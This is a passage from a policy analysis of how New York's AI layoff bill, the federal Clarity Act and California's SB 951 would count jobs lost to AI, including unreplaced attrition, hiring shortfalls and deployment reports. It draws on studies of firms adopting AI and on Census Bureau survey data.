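State officials would have to add up the returns and could count some job losses twice. Suppose a listed holding company owns an insurer with 300 staff, and the insurer lays off 20 of them because of AI. Both companies meet New York's definition of a covered business. The bill does not say whether the parent should leave out its subsidiary's staff, so both could report the same 20 layoffs, making a total of 40.

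The bill also does not limit the estimates to jobs in New York. Block, the payments company, cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and attributed the cut to AI, according to National Law Review. As a listed company doing business in the state, it could report all of the roughly 4,000 job losses to New York, wherever those people worked. If California adopted the same law, both states could count the same 4,000. New York extended the bill to out-of-state employers by replacing "resident in" with "doing business in", but the change made this problem worse. The Clarity Act counts only jobs in the United States but, like the New York bill, has no rule for parent companies and subsidiaries.

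Contractors are more likely to cause an undercount. Suppose a bank ends its contract with a call centre because an AI system now answers its customers, and the call centre lays off 60 people. The bank has displaced none of its own employees, and the call centre may know only that the bank did not renew the contract. Even if the call centre knows the reason, it may believe that only its own use of AI counts. National Law Review interprets the bill as covering effects of "the employer's use of AI", but the text refers only to the use of AI, without specifying whose. The department could resolve this by telling suppliers to include job losses caused by a customer's AI and asking customers to tell suppliers why they ended a contract.

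Both proposals leave out many employers. New York's would not cover ten-person accounting firms, which WARN notices also miss. The Clarity Act would initially leave out private companies of any size. Baker McKenzie, a large law firm that is not publicly traded, cut between 600 and 1,000 employees in February 2026 as part of a shift towards AI tools. Those cuts would not have appeared in a federal return unless the Labor Secretary's rules had extended the reporting requirement to law firms. They would probably have appeared in New York's return, because the firm has an office there.

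Some work may be moving to people who have no employer. Palagashvili finds that applications for new businesses with no sign of plans to hire rose 26.8 per cent between early 2024 and early 2026 in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services. They fell slightly in construction and wholesale trade. Solo self-employment also rose by 20 per cent in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025. These figures do not show whether AI caused the change, or whether people chose to work for themselves or could not find jobs. Neither return could help answer these questions, because each would record at most that a company had fewer employees.

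Surveying a random sample of small firms would be a better way to include them than lowering the threshold. The survey could estimate the total with far fewer forms, provided enough firms answered. With a lower threshold, a ten-person company would spend almost as long on the form as one with sixty staff, and most small firms would have nothing to report.

### What annual, quarterly and monthly returns can warn of

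Regular reports record jobs that have already gone, so they are useful as a warning only to other people in the same kind of work, and only if the losses spread slowly enough for the figures to appear before their jobs go too.

Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 jobs in one occupation at a steady rate from 1 January. The table shows how many would be gone before officials saw the first figures, if every employer reported accurately. The annual return follows New York's deadlines, and the quarterly return follows the natural reading of the Clarity Act. The monthly return is hypothetical and assumes publication 60 days after the month ends.

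| Return | First figures appear after | Jobs gone by then, if the losses take five years | Jobs gone by then, if they take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 18 months | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| Quarterly | 5 months | About 830 | About 2,080 |
| Monthly | 3 months | 500 | 1,250 |

One figure does not show a trend, so officials would probably wait for a second figure before paying for a training programme. With annual reports, that figure would appear after 30 months, when half the jobs would be gone in the slower case and all of them in the faster one. With quarterly reports, it would appear after eight months, when about a third of the jobs would be gone even in the faster case.

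Annual reporting would have been quick enough for the China shock, which continued for more than a decade. If factories had reported their 2001 job losses from import competition on New York's timetable, officials would have had the totals by the end of June 2002, several years before most of the damage was done. AI's effects may come faster, and GovAI asks whether training programmes could expand quickly enough if they do. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, told National Law Review that AI itself changes so quickly that annual totals could mislead legislators.

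Annual figures are still useful for decisions that take a long time, such as how many places a college should offer on a bookkeeping course. Quarterly figures could show job losses spreading from one industry to another in time to move money within the same year's training budget. If they were more detailed, a state could also use them to decide which local employers' workers to contact next.

Quarterly returns would produce the first figures 13 months sooner than annual ones, but monthly returns would save only two more months, because most of the remaining delay comes from collecting and checking the forms. Monthly returns would also require employers to file twelve forms a year instead of four, and the monthly numbers for one occupation in one state would often be too small to distinguish from chance. They would help most in a sudden wave of layoffs, but officials already have weekly unemployment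 claims for that. Adding questions to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as the PREPARE Act proposes, would be a better way to get frequent information on AI, because the Bureau already runs the survey every two weeks.

Asking employers about their plans would give officials more warning than collecting reports more often. Neither the New York bill nor the Clarity Act requires employers to say how many people they expect to need next year, although managers often know this from their hiring budgets. Both bills would let the labour department that collects the reports add questions. Plans change, and employers might be reluctant to disclose them, but officials could learn of some job losses before they happened from even a rough forecast.

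## Counting jobs that disappear when leavers are not replaced

New York's bill and the Clarity Act are both meant to count unreplaced attrition, the jobs that disappear when employers do not replace people who leave.

### How a company shrinks without layoffs

Four numbers determine how many people a company will employ next month:

Staff next month = staff this month − layoffs − other exits + hires

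Other exits include resignations, retirements and deaths. When the calculation covers a single occupation, it must also include people who move into or out of that occupation within the company, for example through promotion.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 2 per cent of them leave each month, and it stops hiring. It will have 980 people after one month, about 960 after two and about 785 after a year (1,000 × 0.98¹²). It will have lost about 215 jobs without laying anyone off or giving any notice. If it had laid off 215 people at one California site within a month, it would have had to give them 60 days' notice.

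Most companies reduce hiring without stopping it. The replacement rate measures how far they have gone. It is the number of hires into an occupation at a firm divided by the number of exits from it over the same period. For the company that starts with 1,000 staff, the rate makes a large difference over a year:

| Replacement rate | Staff after a year | Jobs gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
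| 0.9 | 976 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 886 | 114 |
| 0 | 785 | 215 |

A company that cuts jobs by not replacing leavers can shrink only as fast as its staff leave. If it hired no one, it would lose a fifth of its staff in about 11 months if 2 per cent left each month, and in about 22 months if 1 per cent did. A call centre with high turnover can therefore shrink quite quickly, while a company whose staff rarely quit must either wait or lay people off.

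A low replacement rate means little until officials know what is normal for the firm. The hiring shortfall compares the firm with its own past:

Hiring shortfall = past replacement rate × current exits − current hires

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers replaced every leaver over the past three years. This year 15 handlers leave and it hires 3, so its replacement rate has fallen from 1 to 0.2 and its shortfall is 12. If the insurer had instead been growing, usually hiring 18 handlers for every 15 who left, its past rate would be 1.2 and its shortfall 15. The extra three are new posts it would have created at its past rate, so the shortfall can include jobs that never existed.

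The shortfall can also shrink because workers have fewer jobs to move to. If other insurers stop hiring too, perhaps only 10 handlers will leave. With 3 hires, the first insurer's shortfall would then be 7 instead of 12. Fewer jobs would have disappeared, but someone looking for work would still find 3 openings where there used to be 15. Officials would therefore need to watch the number of hires as well as the shortfall.

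### What else can cause a hiring shortfall

Five insurers could each start the year with 100 claims handlers, lose 15 and hire none, for five different reasons. Their figures for claims handlers would be identical, so officials would need other information to tell the insurers apart.

| Why the insurer hired no handlers | What else happens | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI took over part of the work | The remaining handlers deal with more claims each | Handlers at similar insurers without AI |
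| Sales fell | It stops replacing accountants and sales agents too | Other occupations at the same insurer |
| It outsourced the work | A contractor takes on handlers | Contract staff and payments to suppliers |
| It retitled the job | It hires 15 "claims analysts" to do the same work | Related occupations added together |
| It moved the work | Another of its sites hires 15 handlers | All its sites added together, including those abroad |

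No single comparison is enough. Comparing an insurer with other insurers allows for causes that affect the whole industry, such as higher interest rates reducing hiring. It doesn't allow for one insurer losing customers because its managers are incompetent. A comparison with that insurer's own accountants would be better then, because their numbers would probably fall as well.

Retitled jobs are especially hard to count, because an employer may change the title when AI has changed the work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, found that employers changed both the mix and the content of the junior jobs they advertised, often together. Junior hiring grew in some kinds of job as they became less exposed to AI, and shrank in others as they became more exposed. Officials would count losses that had not happened if they treated every new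 title as a new occupation, but if they merged all similar titles, they could miss a job that had changed so much that the old staff could no longer do it.

### Evidence from firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the online CVs of about 65 million workers to follow employment at more than 280,000 American firms. They could not see which firms had bought AI software, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to introduce or run generative AI. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

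Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower than expected from the comparison with other firms. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The May 2026 version of the study attributes most of the fall to reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. If layoffs had driven the decline, more juniors would have left.

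Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring, about four juniors a quarter, as about 80 per cent, because firms had hired an average of 5.06 juniors a quarter before 2023. That percentage is probably far too high for adopters, since the average appears to include all firms. Adopters were 3.7 per cent of the firms but had about 16 per cent of the employment, so the average adopter was more than four times the size of the average firm. If adopters had hired in proportion to their size, they would each have taken on about 22 juniors a quarter, and four fewer would be a drop of about 18 per cent, which also fits better with a 9 per cent fall in junior employment.

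The decline might have had other causes, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 or the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that before 2022, junior employment had been no more sensitive to interest-rate surprises at adopters than at other firms. The decline remained when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm and allowed for trends in each industry. Junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 per cent more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed.

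Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT and before many firms could have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, though they cannot test this with their data. If firms overestimated AI, some of that hiring may return. A warning based on hiring would then have correctly identified the lost openings but wrongly implied that AI could do the work.

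*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far on hiring, because it uses records of which firms bought an AI tool and has a good way to separate the tool's effects from other causes. The study covers GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to store and manage their code. These firms had regular contract reviews with GitHub, scheduled before Copilot's launch in January 2023. Buying Copilot was easier at a review, when the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already meeting. The review date therefore affected when a firm adopted Copilot but probably had no other connection with its hiring.

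One year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical staff each month. The number of technical staff leaving did not detectably change, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 12 per cent. Firms also advertised 14 per cent fewer technical jobs, but their advertisements did not stay open longer. This suggests that they chose to open fewer posts and were not simply struggling to fill them.

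The 7.6 per cent average includes many firms whose review did not affect whether they had Copilot. For the firms that adopted it because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell by 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. That estimate is much less certain, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The drop was mainly among juniors in jobs with a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent at these firms, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

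Raymond and Dillon also tested several of the other explanations for a hiring shortfall:

- *A general hiring freeze.* Firms hired as many accountants after their review as before.
- *Annual budgeting.* Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring.
- *Work moving abroad.* Firms did not shift hiring to India, where many have large engineering offices. If anything, hiring slowed more there than at home.
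- *Differences between firms.* Allowing for separate trends by size and sector barely changed the results.

Their data also show why it is not enough to compare a firm's hiring with its own past. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell by a third, from 2.7 per cent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. That is a larger drop than the 29 per cent that Raymond and Dillon attribute to Copilot.

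Comparing adopters with other firms can mislead too. When Raymond and Dillon did this without using the review dates, adopters' hiring appeared to fall by 10.1 per cent after ChatGPT's release and their technical headcount to rise by 6.7 per cent. Adopters had hired heavily in 2021 and kept most of those people, so hiring fell from an unusual peak while headcount stayed high. Someone could therefore use data from the same firms to claim either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

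That criticism applies to Hosseini and Lichtinger's method, although the parallel trends they found before 2023 make it less serious. Both studies found that adopters hired fewer juniors for the work AI does best and that departures did not rise. The studies are not fully independent, because both use employment data that Revelio Labs compiles largely from LinkedIn profiles. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

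Hiring changes well before headcount does. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study employed 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6 per cent drop in hiring means 16 fewer hires a year, or about 2 per cent of the technical staff. The measured fall in headcount after a year was 1.6 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, and at that pace the decline would take about two years to become detectable. Hiring had started to fall about five months after the review, so data on hires could have given officials a warning more than a year before data on headcount.

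Both studies end in the first half of 2025, before companies could buy the business versions of coding tools such as Claude Code. Employers have since announced far more layoffs that they attribute to AI. There is good evidence that firms adjusted mainly by hiring less from 2023 to mid-2025, but firms using more capable tools may be less willing to wait for people to leave.

### How three legal wordings define an unfilled post

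The New York State Senate bill would require businesses to estimate how many "positions previously filled" they have decided not to fill, "in full or in part" because of AI. The Clarity Act, as written in the U.S. Congress, would require employers to report positions "occupied at any point during the prior quarter" that they have decided not to fill for a reason "substantially due" to AI taking over their functions. California's bill would have required a notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation or position because of AI, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

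| What the insurer does because of AI | New York | Clarity Act | California's dropped notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides within weeks not to refill one handler's post, but still hires other handlers | Counts | Counts | Probably no notice |
| Puts the post on hold and never decides | Does not count | Does not count | No notice |
| Decides in May to drop a post that has been empty since December | Counts | Does not count | Notice only if it stops hiring handlers for good |
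| Grows by a fifth without adding handlers | Does not count | Does not count | No notice |
| Stops using freelance handlers for good | Probably does not count | Probably does not count | Notice |

The second row describes the easiest way to avoid reporting, and an employer could do it without meaning to. Managers often leave a post open while they see whether the team can cope. If they review it every few months and never formally abolish it, they have not "decided not to fill" it, and they have certainly not ended hiring permanently. The job may stay empty for years without appearing in any return.

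The fourth row probably matters more, because growth without extra hires accounted for most of the lost hiring in Anthropic's interviews with its customers. If that pattern is typical, the New York and federal clauses would miss most of the lost hiring even if every employer answered fully and accurately. Legislators had a reason to leave these jobs out, since a company can count the people who left but can only guess how many it would have hired.

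The Clarity Act also misses some lost jobs because each return covers only posts occupied in the prior quarter. Suppose a handler leaves on 15 December 2026, and the insurer keeps the post open while it tests an AI system, then decides in May 2027 to do without the post. The return for January to March covers posts occupied between October and December, but the insurer has not yet made its decision. By the return for April to June it has decided, but that return covers only posts occupied between January and March, when this one was empty, so the insurer never has to report it.

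A quick decision can instead cause a post to be counted twice. If a handler leaves on 10 February and the insurer drops the post that month, the post was occupied in both the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. The bill does not require the decision to have been made during the quarter, so on a literal reading the insurer would report the post in two successive returns. The Labor Department could solve both problems by asking for posts dropped during the quarter, whenever the last person left.

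New York's bill sets no time limit on "previously filled", so a decision not to refill a post counts however long the employer takes to make it. But a business could report the same empty post every year, because the bill does not limit the estimate to decisions made during that year. Neither New York's bill nor the Clarity Act excludes posts that became empty through a layoff. An insurer that laid off 20 claims handlers and abolished their posts could report 20 layoffs and 20 unfilled posts, and officials who added the two figures would count 40 lost jobs instead of 20.

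New York's wording and the Clarity Act also require different links to AI. Suppose AI takes over the work of half the handlers and the insurer then needs one fewer supervisor. New York's wording would count the supervisor's post, because AI was at least part of the reason for leaving it empty. The Clarity Act probably would not, because AI did not take over the supervisor's own functions.

### California's notice becomes a study

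An early version of SB 951 required a "technology hiring disruption notice" when an employer stopped hiring for a job "directly and primarily due to" AI or other automation. It would have gone to the state's Employment Development Department and, as Ogletree Deakins noted, to the local workforce board, which arranges help for people looking for work. By June the local board was no longer on the list. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) sets out the seven items that the notice would have contained:

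1. The address of the workplace and the details of a contact person.
2. Whether the action was permanent or temporary.
3. How many posts occupied in the prior quarter the employer had decided not to fill.
4. The occupation and location of those posts.
5. The tasks that people in them had performed.
6. The type of AI or other technology, and who had developed, sold or leased it.
7. Whether the employer had created other jobs as a result, and if so, how many and in which occupations.

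This would have been far more useful to a training office than either of the other two returns. A local official could have learned that an insurer in Sacramento had stopped hiring claims handlers, what work the software now did and whether the insurer was hiring for anything else. The bill called the event that triggered the notice a "technological cessation in hiring". In June it did not make clear whether this could apply while an employer still had people doing the job. The committee's amendments on 1 July specified that it could, which was essential for any early warning. They also covered employers of every size and the end of contracting as well as hiring, so a company that permanently replaced its freelancers with AI would have had to report it.

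However, the trigger was much too narrow. An insurer that cut its hiring of handlers from 15 a year to 1 would not have had to file, because it was still hiring. The second item on the form was also odd, because it allowed the answer "temporary" even though only employers that had stopped hiring permanently had to file. The bill set no date for the notice, saying only that the employer had to give it "when it executes" the cessation. A decision to stop hiring is harder to date than a layoff, especially if no one announces it.

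The notice stayed in the bill until late in the session. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that amendments in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill on 13 August, limited it to contractors and large employers. RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026), from an association of rural counties that wanted public agencies left out, still described the notice as part of the bill on 20 August. LegiScan's *CA SB951* records the final votes in both houses on 31 August. The notice had been removed by then, and CalMatters' record of the bill shows a study in its place.

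Cost may have been one reason. According to the California Legislature's May analysis, *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), the Employment Development Department expected the whole bill to cost it $1.8 million at first and then at least $400,000 a year. The business groups' objection about proving AI's part also applies more to hiring than to layoffs.

The signed text of SB 951 requires the department to report to the legislature by 1 January 2028 on how AI is affecting hiring, including its effects on industries and occupations in each region. The report must contain "one or more" of four things: recommendations for a public notice of hiring cessations, a summary of hiring trends by exposure to AI, a summary of how businesses use AI, or a summary of existing research. The department could therefore comply by summarizing existing research, without making any recommendations. The law does not require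 employers to give the department any information for the report.

The law lists questions the department should consider if it recommends a notice, including when employers should file, what details they should give and how to ensure the information is accurate. A bill passed in 2028 would normally take effect on 1 January 2029, the day the section requiring the study expires. That would be six years after junior hiring began to fall at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied.

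### Reporting staff numbers without a cause

A state could avoid most of these problems by not asking about AI in the staffing return. Each employer would report, for every occupation at every site, how many people it had at the start and end of the quarter and how many joined, left or moved between jobs. An insurer's return might look like this:

| Occupation | Staff at start | Layoffs | Other exits | Net moves from other jobs | Hires | Staff at end |
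|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 100 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 96 |
| Sales agents | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Accountants | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The insurer has replaced one in four of the claims handlers who left and all of the sales agents and accountants who left. A fall in sales is therefore unlikely to explain the unfilled jobs, and officials would have a reason to look at claims handling. They would see the change in the first quarter, whether or not the insurer regarded it as permanent. The figures must also add up, so officials could easily spot some mistakes.

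Managers would not have to estimate how many people they would have employed without AI, and lawyers would not have to decide what "substantially due" means. Most of the numbers are already in payroll or personnel systems. Employers would have to add occupations, which most states' wage records do not include, and use standard codes so that a new job title was not counted as a new job. Officials would still need separate information on AI use to find out whether AI caused the job losses.

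This kind of return would detect some posts that were never created, because a firm that used to hire for growth would fall short of its past replacement rate. It would miss such posts at a company that had used AI from the start. A new insurer that opens with 5 handlers, where an older one would have needed 50, has no past rate for comparison. The return would also miss freelancers unless employers had to count contract workers.

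The measure is weakest at small firms, where a few ordinary resignations can look like a trend. Suppose an accounting firm has ten bookkeepers, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any month, and always replaces those who leave. In more than half of all quarters nobody will leave, so there will be no replacement rate to calculate. The chance that nobody leaves in a whole year is about 9 per cent, so about 90 of every 1,000 such firms would hire no bookkeepers that year even though nothing had changed.

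By a rough calculation, officials could detect a 29 per cent drop in hiring if a firm normally makes about 48 hires, and a 7.6 per cent drop if it normally makes about 690. Chance makes the number of hires vary by about its square root, so a firm that normally hires 48 people will often hire seven more or fewer. A 29 per cent drop from 48 is 14 hires, which is twice the usual variation and just large enough to stand out. If 2 per cent of staff leave each month, a firm needs about 200 people in an occupation to make 48 hires in a year. The firm with ten bookkeepers would need 20 years. These figures are minimums, because the firm's past hiring also varies by chance.

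Officials can avoid this problem by combining the figures from small firms. Twenty firms with ten bookkeepers each would provide as much information in a year as one firm with 200. That works for a large city, but a rural county might have only six such firms, which would normally hire about 14 bookkeepers a year between them. Officials there would have to combine their figures with those of neighbouring counties or wait more than three years to detect even a 29 per cent drop.

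## Reporting AI use before jobs change

A staffing return can show a fall in hiring only after it has begun. A firm would usually file a deployment report earlier, when it started using AI. Salesforce would have filed one eleven months before its layoff notice. Deployment reports would also record which AI systems companies adopted, where and when, as customs declarations did for Chinese imports.

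### Which uses to report

A rule that covered every use of AI would overwhelm the agency with reports. In autumn 2026 about a quarter of American employers told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The country has roughly six million employers, so the rule could produce about 1.5 million reports, many of them about minor uses, such as a shop owner asking a chatbot to write an advertisement.

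The simplest threshold is spending. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. This threshold screens out one-off experiments, but a company with 2,000 staff would meet it by spending five cents per employee a month. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. That figure comes from customers of Ramp, a payments company, and they probably adopt new technology earlier than most businesses.

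Raising the spending threshold would exclude the wrong firms, because AI costs little compared with the labour it can replace. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Stevens, which found that firms spent about three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from online freelance work. At that rate, a firm that dropped $100,000 of freelance work would add about $3,000 to its AI bill. A firm could also stay under the threshold by letting its parent company pay for AI, or by using AI bundled with its existing software.

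Firms can probably estimate how many of their staff use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers this for British firms, along with frequency of use and spending. But many people who use AI may use it only a little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If reporting depended on how many staff use AI, a company that gave everyone a chatbot for emails would have to report, while an insurer whose software settled claims without human handlers might not.

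Some evidence suggests that use by staff is also a poor guide to job losses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed firms' answers to a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in running it, were more likely to report that it had reduced their employment. After accounting for both factors, the paper found no significant link between the number of tasks for which staff used AI and job cuts.

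A better threshold is the share of a task that AI completes without a person, because it directly measures how much work people no longer do. Unless the rule also set a minimum size, this threshold would cover trivial uses such as an email filter that sorts all of a company's spam by itself. Firms could also avoid reporting by having an employee click "approve" on every item.

The rule could instead cover only AI agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal without instructions at each one. Here too, a firm could add a confirmation button and argue that the agent no longer acted on its own. This rule would also have missed most early use. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in the OpenAI study *How Organizations Use AI* that, up to March 2026, ordinary chat still produced the overwhelming majority of output from ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations.

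| Threshold | Trivial use it would catch | Serious use it could miss | Easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | A large firm with a few subscriptions | A cheap tool that replaces freelancers | Buy AI bundled with other software |
| Share of staff using AI | A chatbot for everyone's emails | Claims software that no handler uses | Leave staff to use personal accounts |
| Share of a task completed without a person | A spam filter | A tool that halves the time a handler needs | Add an approval click |
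| Agents acting on their own | An assistant that books meetings | A simple model that sorts every claim | Add a confirmation button |

A workable rule would require companies to report when AI completed at least 10 per cent of a task that had occupied the equivalent of five full-time staff in the previous year, or cut the staff time needed for that task by 10 per cent. It would exclude spam filters, because they don't replace work that staff were doing. Companies could no longer avoid reporting by having an employee click to approve the AI's output. The agency would also have to publish a list of tasks. Otherwise an insurer could split claims handling into a dozen small tasks, each occupying fewer than five people. The Labor Department's O*NET database, which describes the tasks in each occupation, would be a good starting point.

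### A report with eight fields

Suppose the insurer with 100 claims handlers introduces software that takes over a fifth of their work. The department deals with 10,000 claims a month. Its report might look like this:

| Field | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Task | Checking routine home and motor claims and approving payment |
| 2. Occupation that did the task | Claims handlers |
| 3. Place and staff in scope | Columbus, Ohio: 100, including 30 who work from home |
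| 4. Start date | 1 March 2027 |
| 5. Share completed without a person | 25 per cent (2,500 of 10,000 claims a month) |
| 6. Staff hours per 100 claims | 160 before, 128 now |
| 7. System and supplier | Document-processing software; supplier's name |
| 8. Share expected in twelve months | 40 per cent |

The insurer's answers describe the work, and most would come from its claims system and personnel records. It doesn't have to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated or will eliminate. The seventh answer is the most likely to raise objections about trade secrets.

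The sixth field is necessary because routine claims take less time than difficult ones. The software completes 25 per cent of the claims but saves only 20 per cent of the hours, or 3,200 a month, about what 20 full-time handlers work. The sixth field also reveals automation that a brief human approval would hide from the fifth. If a handler spent two minutes approving each of the 2,500 claims, the insurer could truthfully enter zero in the fifth field, but the hours in the sixth would still fall from 160 to about 129.

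The start date needs a strict definition, because companies often test a system before relying on it. Salesforce gave two start dates for its own help site, a few months apart. The date the software first completed a real customer's claim would be hard to dispute, since the system would have logged it.

Firms would also need to update their reports, perhaps whenever the automated share rose by ten percentage points. Chatterji and colleagues found that among organisations already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025, the amount of text it generated had roughly quadrupled by March 2026. If these organisations had reported only their first use, their reports would have left out that growth.

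The eighth field would give officials more lead time, and there is some reason to trust firms' answers, at least in total. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 per cent of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, described by TechInformed, found that over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026 and just over 21 per cent were. In 2023, however, firms had overestimated how much they would use it. Even when the total is accurate, individual forecasts can be wrong, since firms that dropped their plans may have offset others that adopted AI unexpectedly.

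### Comparing adopters with similar firms

An agency could use start dates and staffing records to compare AI adopters with similar firms, as Palagashvili proposes. It would match each deployment report to the firm's staffing returns by employer number and line up the figures by quarters before and after the start date. If the adopter were an insurer, the agency would then find insurers of similar size, market and past growth that had not started using AI for the same task.

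The basic calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the two groups' changes:

Estimated effect = (Y_adopters, after − Y_adopters, before) − (Y_others, after − Y_others, before)

Y is the number of claims handlers, with each group's level at the start date set to 100. Suppose adopters average 120 handlers at the start date and 108 a year later, so their index falls to 90. The other insurers go from 80 to 76, an index of 95. The estimated effect is (90 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −5, meaning that adopters have fewer handlers than they would have had without AI, by 5 per cent of their starting number, or six people for the average adopter. Subtracting the raw numbers would give eight, because it ignores that a large insurer loses more jobs in a general downturn than a small one.

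The result is right only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Struggling insurers might buy AI to cut costs, and the calculation would then attribute job losses to the software that would have happened anyway. If growing insurers buy it first, their growth could hide the losses it causes. The agency can check for these problems by comparing the two groups in the year before the start date.

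| Adopters' staff in the year before | Other insurers' staff in the year before | Estimated effect | Effect if both trends would have continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | −5% | −5% | −5% |
| −8% | −5% | −5% | −2% |
| −1% | −5% | −5% | −9% |

The last column is only as good as the assumption behind it. A struggling insurer might have recovered anyway, or collapsed.

Competition can even reverse the result. If adopters cut their prices and win customers, they might keep all their handlers while the other insurers lose 5 per cent of theirs. The calculation would then show AI increasing employment by 5 per cent, although no insurer had added jobs. Unreported use causes a different error. If AI reduced claims staff by 5 per cent at every insurer using it, and half of the insurers counted as non-adopters used it without reporting it, the estimated reduction would be only about 2.5 per cent.

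Two studies of this kind used different signs of adoption and reached opposite conclusions. Hosseini and Lichtinger dated adoption from each firm's first relevant job advertisement. They found that junior employment at adopters began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. They caution that firms may start using AI before they advertise or long afterwards, which would make the timing less precise.

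Kharazian and colleagues used payments to AI suppliers to identify when adoption began at 5,633 firms, and compared each adopter with firms that adopted later. Over the first two years after adoption, employment rose by about 10 per cent at the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, and entry-level employment rose by 12 per cent. Employment did not detectably change at the other adopters.

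The growth figures are hard to attribute to AI. The heavy spenders paid an average of about $34 per employee a month, yet by the study's estimates they were 32 per cent larger after eighteen months, and 57 per cent larger after two years, than they would otherwise have been. In three of the eleven months tested before adoption, their employment already differed significantly from that of the later adopters. Venture capital may explain much of this, because it backed 34 per cent of adopters and fewer than 10 per cent of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy software at the same time.

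The two studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest. Heavy spenders had 27 staff on average, while lighter spenders had 193 and were more like the large firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger counted as adopters. Among the lighter spenders, the share of staff in entry-level jobs fell by half a percentage point, a small change but in the same direction that Hosseini and Lichtinger found.

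Neither payments nor advertisements show which task AI took over, so both studies had to compare whole firms or broad groups of jobs. With deployment reports, researchers could compare claims handlers alone, if enough insurers reported. If the yearly change in claims staff typically varies by 15 percentage points from one insurer to another, an agency would need about 140 adopters and 140 similar non-adopters to have a good chance of detecting a 5 per cent effect. Few states have that many large insurers, so a federal agency would be better placed to do this.

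The results would also take time. If an insurer started using AI on 1 March 2027, a full-year comparison would need staffing figures up to March 2028, which would arrive around the end of April. That would be too late to warn many of the insurer's own handlers, but not too late to warn handlers at firms that had not yet adopted AI.

### What existing surveys and usage records show

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best public record of how many firms use AI. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in six rotating groups, so the Bureau can publish new figures every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, describes the latest change in wording. Since November 2025 the Bureau had asked whether a business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". To comply with an executive order, in October 2026 it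 replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by the old name in brackets.

| Two-week period ending | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | The same | 19.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | Super Intelligence in any business function | 24.2% |
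| 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

These rates come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Bureau's data. The new name had no obvious effect on the share answering yes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they used AI rose to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

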